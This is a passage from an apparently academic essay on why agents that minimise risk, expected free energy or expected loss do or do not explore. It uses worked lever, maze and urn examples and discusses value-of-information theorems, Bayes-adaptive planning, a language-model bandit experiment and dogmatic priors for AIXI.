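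Fixed preferences answer the point about hunger, because a certain outcome can still have a high loss. But Sun and Firestone doubt that human predictions are fixed in the right way. A thirsty person who predicts that they will drink can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and people on a religious fast seem to drop it. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply that people make optimistic predictions with varying confidence. The body expects enough glucose even in a famine, which drives the search for food, while a hunger striker temporarily places more confidence in a social expectation than in a bodily one. The philosopher Colin Klein sides with Sun and Firestone, and thinks predictive processing arguably lacks a satisfying account of motivation.

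Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, change the agent's objective rather than its preferences. They argue that an agent must minimise expected free energy to keep its errors low in the long run, and that the information-gain term in this score draws it towards novel experiences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* also credits expected free energy with solving the problem, but the reason it gives concerns only preferences: humans don't expect to spend long in dark rooms, "although a bat might".

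These answers address two problems that are easy to confuse. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes why agents avoid barren places from what makes them actively explore new ones. *The Problems with Prediction* likewise separates specifying where an animal will settle from explaining how it explores and exploits once there. Friston's appeal to expectations can explain why an animal leaves a dark room, but it doesn't explain why the animal would leave a pleasant one.

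### A comfortable room

The animal that expects light nine moments in ten would average even less surprise, 0.11 nats, in a room that was always lit. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, extend this idea to a "Homeostatic Room", with a thermostat, a drip that supplies the right balance of electrolytes, and equipment for every other bodily need. The room should be ideal for an agent that minimises surprise, but they doubt that a person would stay.

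A defender of predictive processing could add friends and hikes to the list of things people expect. Sun and Firestone object that this brings back the desires that the theory was supposed to replace. Their objection matters little for the risk-only agent, because its preferences are meant to be desires. But a longer list of preferences only adds to what the room must contain. Once the room also offers friends and hikes, the agent has no reason to leave.

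The room doesn't even have to be ideal. It only has to be better than the agent's average estimate of what lies outside, as the left arm was for the rat. In the example with levers A and B, no preference for payouts, however strong or mild, changes the choice of an agent that minimises Bayes risk. A pays six times in ten and the agent expects B to pay five times in ten, so

$$\text{Bayes risk}(B)-\text{Bayes risk}(A)=0.1\times\ln\frac{C(\text{payout})}{C(\text{nothing})}.$$

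The difference is positive whenever the agent prefers a payout to nothing. A stronger preference makes the difference larger, but the agent takes A however strong or weak that preference is. If the agent had no preference, the two levers would tie. If it preferred to get nothing, it would try B, but a single payout would raise B's predicted rate to 0.82, and the agent would go back to A.

The same construction works for any agent that prefers one outcome to another, if the two levers produce the preferred outcome as often as A and B produce a payout. Different preferences can help an agent avoid a particular trap, as they did for the rat that cared only about food pellets, but no ranking of outcomes protects it from every trap.

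### Peaked, broad and flat preferences

KL risk offers more hope because it equals Bayes risk minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so it favours plans with varied results. The size of this entropy bonus never exceeds $\ln n$ when there are $n$ possible outcomes, which is 0.69 nats for a lever. Differences in Bayes risk, by contrast, grow without limit as preferences sharpen. An agent with sharply peaked preferences therefore behaves almost as if it minimised Bayes risk alone. If all $n$ outcomes are equally preferred, every plan has the same Bayes risk and only the bonus matters:

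$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big]=\ln n-H\big[q(o\mid\pi)\big].$$

The table gives the outcome KL risk of one pull, in nats, for agents with different preferences. It includes a third lever that the agent knows pays half the time.

| Preferred chance of a payout | Lever A | Lever B | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (sharply peaked) | 1.18 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
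| 0.60 (broad) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 (flat) | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The agent prefers B to A only if its preferred chance of a payout is below about 0.55. A preference of 0.60 is broad, but it matches lever A exactly, so the agent cannot improve on A and stays with it.

Even when preferences are flat, the agent has no more reason to pull B than to pull the fair coin. It could learn something only from B, but it predicts the same outcomes for both, and KL risk depends only on those predictions. If the agent does try B, the first result moves B's predicted payout rate to 0.82 or 0.18. Either way, B's KL risk rises to 0.22 nats, because the agent can now predict B better. It then keeps pulling the coin, which stays unpredictable however often the agent pulls it.

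In the rat's maze, broad preferences get the rat out of the left arm but can then keep it in the right arm when the left is better. If we halve all its utilities, a rat that minimises Bayes risk chooses as before. But for a rat that minimises KL risk, the left arm's advantage in Bayes risk at even odds falls from 1 nat to 0.5. That is less than the right arm's entropy bonus of 0.69, so the rat goes right on the first trial. This helps if the right arm gives a reward three times in four. If it gives a reward only half the time, the left arm is better, but the rat still goes right even after seeing 250 results of each kind. The curious rat in the simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues soon left such an arm.

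Animals' preferences may also be too narrow for the bonus to matter. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* first covers systems whose long-run states have high or low entropy, then specialises to low entropy to describe biological systems. If an animal's preferences reflect the narrow range of states in which it can survive, they are peaked, at least for bodily quantities such as temperature.

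### Preferring variety or knowledge

Friston's answer to the dark-room problem also includes a more specific preference. He says an animal in a changing world must have a model that includes wandering from one sensory state to another. The rat could have a simple version of this preference, an extra utility $v$ for entering a different arm from last time.

On the first trial after a visit to the left arm, the rat compares 2 for staying with $1+v$ for going right, so it goes right if $v$ is above 1. Suppose $v$ is 1.5. If the rat finds the right arm empty, its estimate of the chance of a reward there falls to 0.25 and the arm's expected utility falls to −0.5. It then returns to the left arm and stays there, because going right is worth only 1 even with the extra 1.5. If it finds a reward, it starts to alternate, and continues as long as it values the right arm at between 0.5 and 3.5, even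 if it becomes certain that one arm is better.

A preference for variety also directs the rat towards change, which need not involve anything unknown. If we add a second safe arm that always holds the small reward, the rat can leave one safe arm for the other, with an expected utility of $2+v$, or for the uncertain arm, with an expected utility of $1+v$. Because $v$ appears in both totals, it can't affect the choice. The rat alternates between the two safe arms and never enters the uncertain one.

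To avoid this, the agent could prefer knowledge itself. Suppose its loss after each pull includes the entropy of its remaining belief about B. Its total expected loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln C(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[H[q(s\mid o)]\big]=\text{Bayes risk}+H[q(s)]-\text{expected information gain}.$$

The agent's current uncertainty, $H[q(s)]$, is the same for both levers, so this loss ranks them as expected free energy does. If the agent prefers a payout with probability 0.9, the total is 1.68 nats for A and 1.53 for B, so the agent pulls B.

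An agent with a preference for information gain minimises an expected loss, but it isn't risk-only in the sense used here. Prior preferences apply to outcomes or states of the world, whereas this loss depends on what the agent believes. The same payout from B can have a different loss on the first pull than on the hundredth. The agent still values information separately, even if we call that value a preference. Van de Cruys and colleagues make a similar addition when they propose that people expect to keep reducing their errors, and that this expectation draws them to rich environments.

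An agent can also have an ordinary preference that it can satisfy only by knowing something, such as a preference for correctly naming the make of lever B. This agent is still risk-only. Like any other risk-only agent, it has a reason to investigate only if its plan is contingent, so that its answer can depend on what it sees.

### Caution and certainty traps

One feature of an agent's preferences that makes exploration less likely is the direction in which KL risk compares distributions. KL risk averages over the outcomes the agent predicts, so it heavily penalises any plan with a noticeable chance of an outcome the agent strongly disfavours. It does not comparably penalise a plan for missing some of the outcomes the agent likes. The agent can therefore settle on one peak of its preferences and ignore the others, which Da Costa and colleagues call "mode matching".

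Suppose an animal likes berries and nuts equally and gives poison a preference of one in a thousand. A familiar patch always provides berries and only berries. In an unfamiliar patch, the animal expects berries or nuts with probability 0.4 each and poison with probability 0.2. The KL risk is 0.69 nats for the familiar patch and 0.88 for the unfamiliar one, so the animal stays in the familiar patch. If it instead minimised the divergence from its preferences to its predictions, it would go to the unfamiliar patch. That divergence is 0.22 nats for the unfamiliar patch and infinite for the familiar one, which never provides nuts.

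The 20 per cent chance of poison might only reflect doubt about whether the patch is safe, which a cautious inspection could remove. KL risk is the same whether the 20 per cent comes from that doubt or from poison that turns up at random on one visit in five.

Another form of caution is ambiguity aversion, which penalises the agent's doubt directly. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean unknown odds. In *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases*, Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2017) study how ambiguity aversion affects an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly and learns only from the results of its own actions.

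Their main example is an urn in which one third of the balls are black and the rest are yellow or green in unknown proportions. Each round the agent bets on black or yellow, wins one euro if it is right, and learns only whether it has won. It thinks that the share of yellow balls is equally likely to be two thirds, one third or zero. The value of a bet is

$$V(a)=-\frac1\lambda\ln\sum_p\mu(p)\,e^{-\lambda R(a,p)},$$

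where $\mu(p)$ is the agent's belief in composition $p$, $R(a,p)$ is the chance of winning under that composition, and a larger $\lambda$ means more ambiguity aversion. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. Black wins one time in three under every composition, so it is always worth 0.333. Yellow has the same average chance of winning, but its chance varies between compositions, which lowers its value.

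The agent can bet on black forever, or it can try yellow once and stay with it only if it wins. We can use the published formulas to calculate how patient the agent must be, as measured by its discount factor, to try yellow.

| Ambiguity aversion, $\lambda$ | Value of yellow now | Value of each later bet after trying yellow | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.407 | Any above 0 |
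| 1 | 0.297 | 0.402 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.369 | 0.87 |

Ambiguity aversion reduces the value of the experiment in two ways. It lowers the value of the first yellow bet, and it lowers that of the later bets because the benefit of having experimented depends on which composition is true.

Battigalli and colleagues explain the general mechanism. An action can teach the agent something only if the models the agent considers possible assign different probabilities to the action's results. If those results also determine the payoff, the same difference makes the action ambiguous, so the agent tends to avoid informative actions. Meanwhile, it learns the odds of the actions it takes often, which makes them less ambiguous and more attractive. Battigalli and colleagues call the result a "certainty trap".

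If two thirds of the balls are yellow, an agent that always bets on black wins half as often as it could. Trying yellow once doesn't always prevent this. With $\lambda=1$ and a discount factor of 0.39, the agent tries yellow, but one time in three it loses that bet and then bets on black for ever.

Strong ambiguity aversion can also stop an agent from using information that it gets without giving anything up. In a variant of the example, the agent can bet on black and still see the colour of the ball, and the share of yellow balls is either five twelfths or one quarter. With $\lambda=10$, the agent's best plan at the start is to watch the first draw and switch to yellow if a yellow ball appears. But once it has seen a yellow ball, it values a bet on yellow at only 0.321, so it stays with black.

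These examples don't establish a general law. Battigalli and colleagues report a counterexample to the conjecture that more ambiguity aversion always means less experimentation and a greater chance of ending in a trap. Ambiguity aversion also isn't necessary for the trap, since the rat gets trapped without it. Lever B and a fair coin have the same Bayes risk, but an ambiguity-averse agent with $\lambda=2$ values the coin at 0.5 and B at only 0.35.

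Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ has the opposite effect. With $\lambda=-2$, lever B is worth 0.65 and lever A is worth 0.6, so the agent tries B. The coin is still worth 0.5, which shows that the agent is drawn to unknown odds and not to random results. K-learning uses the same formula, apart from a logarithm and a constant that don't affect the ranking. The agent wants payouts as much as it did before, and it explores because its uncertainty about a lever's odds now raises that lever's value.

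## Can planning ahead produce exploration by itself?

The agent with levers A and B stays with A because it judges each pull on its own. Suppose instead that it has two pulls left and chooses the second after seeing the result of the first. If it pulls A twice, it misses 0.8 payouts on average. If it starts with B, it misses 0.5 payouts on that pull but learns something. When B pays, the agent expects it to pay 82 per cent of the time and pulls it again. When B doesn't pay, the agent goes back to A. The two results are equally likely, so the expected number of missed payouts is

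$$0.5+\tfrac12(0.18)+\tfrac12(0.40)=0.79.$$

The agent therefore tries B, and its only reason is to reduce its loss.

This is a serious objection to the claim that a risk-only agent does not explore. The agent's loss has no term for information, but the agent still explores because it adds up its losses over both pulls and compares contingent plans. Wei notes that an agent that plans optimally over its own beliefs already balances exploration against exploitation, although reinforcement learning may seem at first to lack epistemic value.

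### Free information never raises expected loss

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem behind this result: an agent that can make a free observation before it acts never expects to do worse by making it. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 book and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

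The proof is short. Let $q(s)$ be the agent's belief about the unknown fact $s$, and $\ell(s,a)$ the loss from action $a$ if $s$ is true. Define

$$g(o,a)=\sum_s q(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,\ell(s,a),$$

which is the part of the expected loss of $a$ that comes from cases where the agent observes $o$. Let $a^*$ be the action the agent would take without looking. After seeing $o$, the agent can still take $a^*$, so its best action is at least as good:

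$$\min_a g(o,a)\le g(o,a^*)\quad\text{for every } o.$$

Adding up both sides over all observations gives

$$\sum_o\min_a g(o,a)\;\le\;\sum_o g(o,a^*)=\sum_s q(s)\,\ell(s,a^*).$$

The left side is the expected loss of looking and then choosing, and the right side is the expected loss of choosing now. The two are equal only if $a^*$ remains a best choice after every observation the agent thinks possible.

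Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, explains the theorem with a graph of expected utility against belief. In the lever example, A has an expected loss of 0.4 whatever the agent believes about B. B's expected loss falls linearly from 0.9 when the agent is certain that B is the bad make to 0.1 when it is certain that B is the good one. The two lines cross when the agent's probability that B is the good make is 0.625. Suppose the agent has one pull left and can first watch somebody else pull B. Its probability that B is the good make moves from 0.5 to either 0.1 or 0.9, and its expected loss falls from 0.4 to an average of 0.29. An observation that could move that probability only to 0.4 or 0.6 would give the agent 0.02 nats of information but would not reduce its expected loss, since it would pull A either way.

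Skyrms points out that the theorem assumes that making the observation does not change the facts that matter, as it would if someone struck a match to check that it was dry. The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. If the agent expects to misread the evidence, it can reasonably decline to make the observation.

Under some theories of choice, an agent can prefer to refuse free information even when these conditions hold. Skyrms gives a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The player may also take a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, recommends taking only the opaque box. But if the predictor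 is equally reliable about players who look inside the opaque box first, a follower of this theory would refuse a free look. This is because they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how such agents decide.

The argument that planning ahead produces exploration depends on Bayes risk and does not hold for every kind of risk. Suppose an agent minimises outcome KL risk, has equal preferences for a payout and no payout, and must choose once between A and B. Without further information, it chooses B, whose KL risk is zero. If it first watches someone pull B, B's KL risk rises to 0.22 nats whatever the result, so the agent chooses A, whose KL risk is 0.02 nats. The free information raises the agent's expected KL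 risk, so the agent would prefer not to have it.

### Treating a belief as part of the situation

The agent gives up an expected 0.1 payouts by pulling B. To decide whether the observation is worth that loss, it has to work out what it would do after each possible result.

The standard framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the agent acts, the hidden state may change in a way that depends on the action, and the agent receives an observation that may only partly reveal the new state. The agent's current belief summarises everything useful in its history, so a planner can treat that belief as the state of a new problem. The best expected loss over the next $n$ steps is then

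$$V_n(q)=\min_a\Big\{\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ell(s,a)\big]+\sum_o q(o\mid a)\,V_{n-1}(q_{a,o})\Big\},\qquad V_0=0.$$

Here $q_{a,o}$ is the belief the agent will hold after taking action $a$ and seeing $o$. The first term is the loss the agent expects now, and the second is the loss it expects later, given what it will have learned. The agent works backwards from the final step. The calculation for two pulls of the levers is this equation with $n=2$.

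The same method covers an agent that can see its surroundings but does not know how they work. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes the usual construction, a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which combines the visible state with the history of actions and results. The agent knows the rules of this enlarged problem even though it does not know the rules of the real world, because Bayes' rule fixes how each result will change its belief. An agent that simply takes the best action in the enlarged problem explores the real world exactly as much as its beliefs justify.

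This helps resolve a disagreement. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* argues that maximising expected reward does not naturally accommodate information-seeking. That argument concerns a policy that chooses actions from the physical state alone, and so cannot take into account what the agent has learned. If the state also includes the agent's belief, gaining information can lower expected loss just as moving to a better place can. Cooper and Velasquez likewise say that information in standard POMDPs has value only through its eventual effect on reward.

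Planning ahead gives an agent no reason to seek information if it wrongly assumes that it will receive that information anyway. Wei discusses a shortcut called QMDP, in which the planner assumes that it will see the true state after its next action. A mouse using QMDP in the maze of Sajid and colleagues would expect to know where the cheese is after any first move, so waiting in the centre would look as good as visiting the cue.

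Active inference also has a recursive form of planning over beliefs, which Friston and colleagues call sophisticated inference. The agent scores each action by considering the beliefs it would hold after each possible observation. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* compares this scheme with the standard one in the limit of infinitely sharp preferences. When the agent knows how its actions change the state and updates exactly, the standard scheme maximises reward only one step ahead, while the recursive scheme can do so over any finite number of steps. The information term has no weight in that limit, so any information-seeking comes from the recursion. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives the corresponding reason, which is that the recursive calculation keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its present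 plan.

### The cue and the uncertain arm

In the maze of Sajid and colleagues, the mouse assigns a utility of 6 to finding the cheese and −6 to missing it. The correct arm rewards it 98 per cent of the time, so entering that arm is worth

$$0.98\times 6-0.02\times 6=5.76,$$

and entering the other is worth −5.76. At even odds the two cancel out, so every fixed plan is worth 0, whether or not it ends in an arm. The contingent plan "cue, then whichever arm it indicates" is worth 5.76, because the cue is always right about the location of the cheese. A mouse that maximises expected utility over contingent plans would therefore visit the cue on every trial.

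The cue is worth less to a mouse that already has a good idea of where the cheese is. Suppose it has learned that the cheese is on the left 92 per cent of the time. Going left without checking the cue is then worth 4.84, and the cue adds only 0.92. The mouse should still check only if it gains more than it loses by doing so. Sajid and colleagues also recorded a performance score, which the mice did not use in their decisions: 10 for going straight to the correct arm, −10 for going to the wrong one and 5 for visiting the cue first. A mouse that planned with these scores would check the cue if both arms were equally likely, since a blind guess is worth 0 on average. If it gave the left arm a probability above 0.75, it would go straight there. Planning therefore produces exploration, but the exploration stops when the information is worth less than what the mouse loses by getting it.

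The rat in the safe-versus-risky task has no cue and can learn about the right arm only by going there. Its prior counts of 0.25 for each result correspond to a Beta(0.25, 0.25) distribution over the arm's chance of paying. Under exact Bayesian updating, each visit adds a whole count, so one win would raise its estimate to

$$\frac{1.25}{1.50}=0.83,$$

and the arm's expected utility to 3. (The simulations by Schwartenbeck and colleagues added half a count, which gave a smaller rise.) One loss would lower the estimate to 0.17, and the rat would return to the left arm for its usual 2.

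On its first visit to the right arm, the rat expects 1 unit instead of the 2 it would get from the left. On each later trial, it is equally likely to get 3 or 2, which averages 0.5 more than the left arm gives. If it tries the right arm once and then settles on an arm according to the result, its expected totals are as follows.

| Trials left, including the present one | Always go left | Try the right arm, then settle |
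|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8.5 |
| 32 | 64 | 78.5 |

Trying the right arm is clearly worthwhile if at least three trials will follow. With only two to follow, this simple plan breaks even. But the rat doesn't have to commit to an arm after one result. If it wins and then loses, its estimate returns to 0.5 and it can go left on the last trial. This option raises the expected total from 6 to 6.08. A rat that plans fully would therefore try the right arm with only three trials left, including the try itself.

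These figures are expectations under the rat's own beliefs. If the right arm really pays three times in four, trying it once and then settling earns an average of 76.1 over 32 trials, compared with 64 for always going left and 80 for always going right. It falls 3.9 short of 80 only because, in one case in four, the rat finds the right arm empty on its first visit and settles on the left.

### Expected free energy as an approximation

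An agent restricted to fixed plans can't account for the benefit of acting on what it learns. Wei asks whether adding information gain to the score for each plan could make up for this, and compares two fixed-plan agents with a planner that anticipates its own belief updates. One fixed-plan agent scores plans by reward alone, and the other uses expected free energy, which includes information gain. Both update their beliefs when real observations arrive.

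Wei proves an upper limit on how far each agent can fall short of the optimal planner. For the reward-only agent the limit is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I,$$

and for the expected-free-energy agent it is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I-\frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I.$$

Here $I$ is the average information gain per step when the optimal planner acts, $\varepsilon$ measures how poorly the fixed planner rates the optimal planner's actions, and $C$ limits how much more often the weaker agents reach a given situation than the optimal planner does. As before, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The extra term in the second limit comes from epistemic value.

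The improvement can be small. As a share of the part of the limit that depends on information, it is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma R_{\max}}.$$

If the largest reward is 1, this is about 11 per cent for a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 per cent for 0.99. Both expressions are also worst-case limits, so the agent with the lower limit does not necessarily perform better.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions, including that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. An agent can never gain more information about a hidden fact than its present uncertainty, which is at most $\ln n$ for $n$ possibilities. Gaining 2 nats therefore requires at least eight possibilities, and the agent must keep gaining that much for as long as it acts. The mouse's cue provides 0.69 nats and does so only once. Wei calls the assumptions conservative and notes that in many practical problems the value of information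 soon falls to zero, after which the three agents behave almost alike.

Information gain can also be a poor proxy for the value of information in a particular case. The cue provides 0.69 nats regardless of the cheese's utility, but the benefit of acting on the cue grows in proportion to the utilities at stake. With utilities of 6 and −6, a fixed planner given a bonus of 0.69 would not give up one unit of utility to see the cue, whereas a contingent planner would give up any amount less than 5.76.

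Wei also distinguishes sophisticated inference, whose recursive planning already counts the rewards that information makes possible. The added information term is therefore no longer needed to correct for an omission, and it makes the agent value information beyond its use unless the agent's preferences are sharp enough to outweigh the term.

### Exploration from training on reward alone

Few agents can carry out the full calculation, but training might teach an agent to act as if it had. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, test whether a neural network trained only on reward will learn to explore. They propose three conditions for this: the same environment recurs long enough for information to be useful, the agent remembers earlier attempts, and its training gives weight to later rewards.

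The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, trained to predict the value of each action from a record of recent actions and results. It took the action with the highest predicted value. In one task it chose among three levers with unknown pay rates, which stayed fixed for a random number of pulls and then changed. Performance is scaled so that random choice scores 0 and an agent that knows the rates scores 1. The comparison methods are Thompson sampling and an epsilon-greedy agent, which takes the lever that looks best except for occasional random pulls.

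| Average length of a block | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pulls | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 pulls | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 pulls | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 pull | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

Rentschler and Roberts take the drop in short blocks as evidence that exploration needs a recurring environment. The last row is weak evidence for this, because no agent can beat random choice when it gets a single pull on three levers it has no information about. Their memory test is more informative. With blocks of 30 pulls, the agent scored 0.55 when it could read the last 64 tokens of its record (tokens are the units the model processes) and −0.05 when it could read only the last 32.

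Rentschler and Roberts removed the third condition by training an agent to maximise only the reward from the present pull. Surprisingly, it did about as well on the levers as before, so planning for later reward can't explain its exploration. They suggest that the network's predictions vary with the details of its record much like random draws from its beliefs, so choosing the lever with the highest predicted reward works like Thompson sampling. As evidence, they report that the agent's choices varied a good deal at first and became more consistent with experience. They acknowledge that they have no theory establishing this mechanism.

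Giving weight to later rewards made more difference in a second task, where the agent had to cross a grid with holes in it to reach a goal. The grid stayed the same for an average of 30 attempts. The agent scored 0.67 when its training gave weight to later attempts and 0.41 when it did not. This is better evidence that valuing future reward can produce useful exploration, although the agent sometimes never found the goal, and sometimes found it early by luck and stopped looking for a shorter route.

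In both tasks, the agent had help with the hardest part of learning to explore, which is gathering informative experience. Rentschler and Roberts generated all its training data from random actions, so the data included informative actions whether or not the agent would have chosen them. They also filled the agent's memory with randomly generated experience before each test. The experiments show that a network can learn an exploratory strategy from reward, but not that it could have gathered the necessary experience by choosing its own actions from the start.

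*First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman, 2023) reports a failure of the same general approach. Agents trained to maximise total reward over a series of attempts can learn to explore, but existing methods get stuck without exploring when exploration means giving up reward in the early attempts. This is probably because early losses lead to more reward later only once the agent has also learned to use what it discovers. Until then, an agent that explores slightly more gets less total reward, so training makes it explore less. An objective can therefore favour exploration even though training never finds the strategy that would score best on it. Norman's remedy is to train one policy only to explore and another only to exploit.

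### The cost of looking far enough ahead

Full planning is easy for the rat because only its wins and losses in the right arm matter, and 32 trials allow only 561 possible pairs of totals. An agent in a world with 100 places and four actions has 400 combinations of place and action to learn about. Even if its knowledge of each combination could take only ten forms, it would have $10^{400}$ possible beliefs to consider.

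Guez and colleagues call exact planning of this kind computationally intractable and offer an approximation. Their planner draws one possible world from the agent's current beliefs, simulates a run through it, and records how well each action did after each imagined history. It then draws another world and repeats the process. They prove that the agent's choices approach the optimal ones as the number of simulations grows without limit.

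Guez and colleagues compared their planner with several methods, including one that gives the agent a bonus for rarely tried actions. On a maze problem with up to 1.5 seconds of planning per step, their planner earned an average reward of 965 and the bonus method earned 185. On a simpler problem with two loops, the scores were almost equal, at 388 and 386. They say that the early behaviour of such bonus methods is very sensitive to the exact bonus, and that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

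Their own planner also uses an exploration bonus, but inside its simulations. At each point in an imagined history, it picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the action's average simulated return, $N$ is the number of simulations that have reached that point, $n$ is the number that took this action there, and $c$ is a constant. Without the second term, the search could settle on one imagined course of action after a few unlucky simulations and never examine the others. The agent needs no separate value on information when it acts, but its search for a good plan has an exploration problem of its own.

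Looking only a few steps ahead takes less computation, but it can bring the trap back. Suppose the rat always plans for just the present trial and the next. Trying the right arm is then worth 3.5 and staying left is worth 4, so it goes left. On the next trial its beliefs are the same, so it makes the same choice. It never tries the right arm, even if thousands of trials remain and it uses contingent plans throughout.

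Experiments by Cooper and Velasquez suggest that this matters beyond toy examples. They tested planners on problems ranging from a small standard puzzle to an inspection task with more than 65,000 states. Planners with an added information-gain term performed as well as or better than reward-only planners that looked equally far ahead. The term can compensate for a planner's failure to count benefits beyond its horizon, which is a practical reason to include it even if an unlimited planner would not need it.

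### When it is right to stop learning

Even a planner with unlimited computing power may never find the best option, because the information may not be worth the reward it must give up to get it. The value of that information depends partly on how the agent discounts the future. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) makes the general point that an agent that discounts heavily has little reason to explore, since it gives little weight to later rewards.

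Suppose the rat has no fixed number of trials but values each one at $\gamma$ times the one before. Trying the right arm once and then settling is worthwhile if

$$0.5\,(\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\frac{0.5\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}>1,$$

that is, if $\gamma$ is above 2/3. A rat with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore tries the right arm on its first trial.

If the rat finds the arm empty on its first visit, it estimates that the arm gives a reward one time in six. A second visit would then lose an expected 3 units compared with going left. Given the rat's beliefs, learning the arm's exact reward rate without visiting it would gain an average of only about 0.054 units per trial, or 0.49 units in total after discounting. Further learning can't be worth more than this, so the rat is right never to go back. If the arm really gives a reward three times in four, one rat in four will stop visiting it after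 the first visit alone.

The rat chose the plan with the highest expected discounted utility, so it made no mistake by its own standard. But it incurs 0.5 units of regret on every trial for the rest of its life. Whether this counts as a failure to explore depends on whether expected discounted utility or regret is the right standard for the agent, and no result about planning can determine which.

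Economists have studied this kind of optimal incomplete learning since 1974, when Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that does not know the demand at each of two prices. A shop that plans optimally but discounts its profits may end up charging the worse price for ever. In 1988 David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer found that, in a more general class of problems, the agent's beliefs always settle, but may do so before the agent has learned the truth, at a point where the best action reveals nothing more.

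The myopic seller with two demand curves got stuck at a price of 1 in this way, and Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that sellers who care about future profits can get stuck too. In *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, Loertscher and McLennan (2020) extend this result to agents with more than two possible models of the world. They call a belief critical if the best action for the present period under that belief reveals nothing. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, if a myopic agent can get trapped near a critical belief, so can an optimal planner that gives a small enough positive weight to the future.

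The mechanism resembles a ratchet. Close to a critical belief, the agent's best action is nearly uninformative, so each observation moves its belief only slightly. Suppose each observation is equally likely to halve the distance from the critical belief or to increase it by half. The average distance doesn't change, as Bayes' rule requires. But one move of each kind multiplies the distance by

$$0.5\times1.5=0.75,$$

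and after ten of each, only about 6 per cent of it remains. The agent usually drifts towards the point where it learns nothing, even though no single observation is biased in that direction. Loertscher and McLennan show that the outcome depends on the average logarithm of the distance. If the logarithm falls on average, an agent that starts close enough to the critical belief is very likely to get trapped. If it rises, the agent escapes.

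More patience can remove this trap. Loertscher and McLennan explain that in McLennan's example, a seller that gives enough weight to the future jumps from one side of the uninformative price to the other as its belief changes. It avoids prices close to the uninformative one because they would slow its learning too much. But even a patient agent faces an obstacle when it can choose only among separate options, like the rat's two arms. It can't experiment by a small amount, so each experiment gives up at least some minimum amount of expected immediate reward.

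### A prior that makes deviation too frightening

The agents so far stop learning because the information isn't worth the reward they would give up to get it. An agent's prior can also make it expect to lose an enormous amount of reward by exploring. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable environment. AIXI gives each environment a prior probability, updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. Although its planning leaves nothing out, its prior can make it follow almost any fixed policy.

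To construct such a prior, Leike and Hutter pick any computable policy, such as "always pull lever A", and invent an environment that produces the same results as the agent's ordinary model of the world while the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the environment gives it zero reward for ever. Leike and Hutter call the prior that favours this environment dogmatic.

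The agent can't disprove the threat by obeying. Both models predict the same results for an obedient agent, so Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights unchanged. Leike and Hutter choose these weights so that, for any small number $\varepsilon$, the punishing environment has a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if disobedience would bring the maximum reward under the ordinary model, its expected value is at most

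$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon.$$

The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects an average reward above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it gives the threat a probability of about 91 per cent and will follow a policy that earns 0.11, even if another policy would earn 1.

A less pessimistic belief is enough to keep an agent at lever A. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that touching B will permanently stop both levers from paying. Even if it is sure that B would otherwise pay every time, it expects B to earn at most 0.5 per pull, while A earns 0.6. Giving more weight to future rewards does not change its choice, because the possible loss would last as long as the possible gain.

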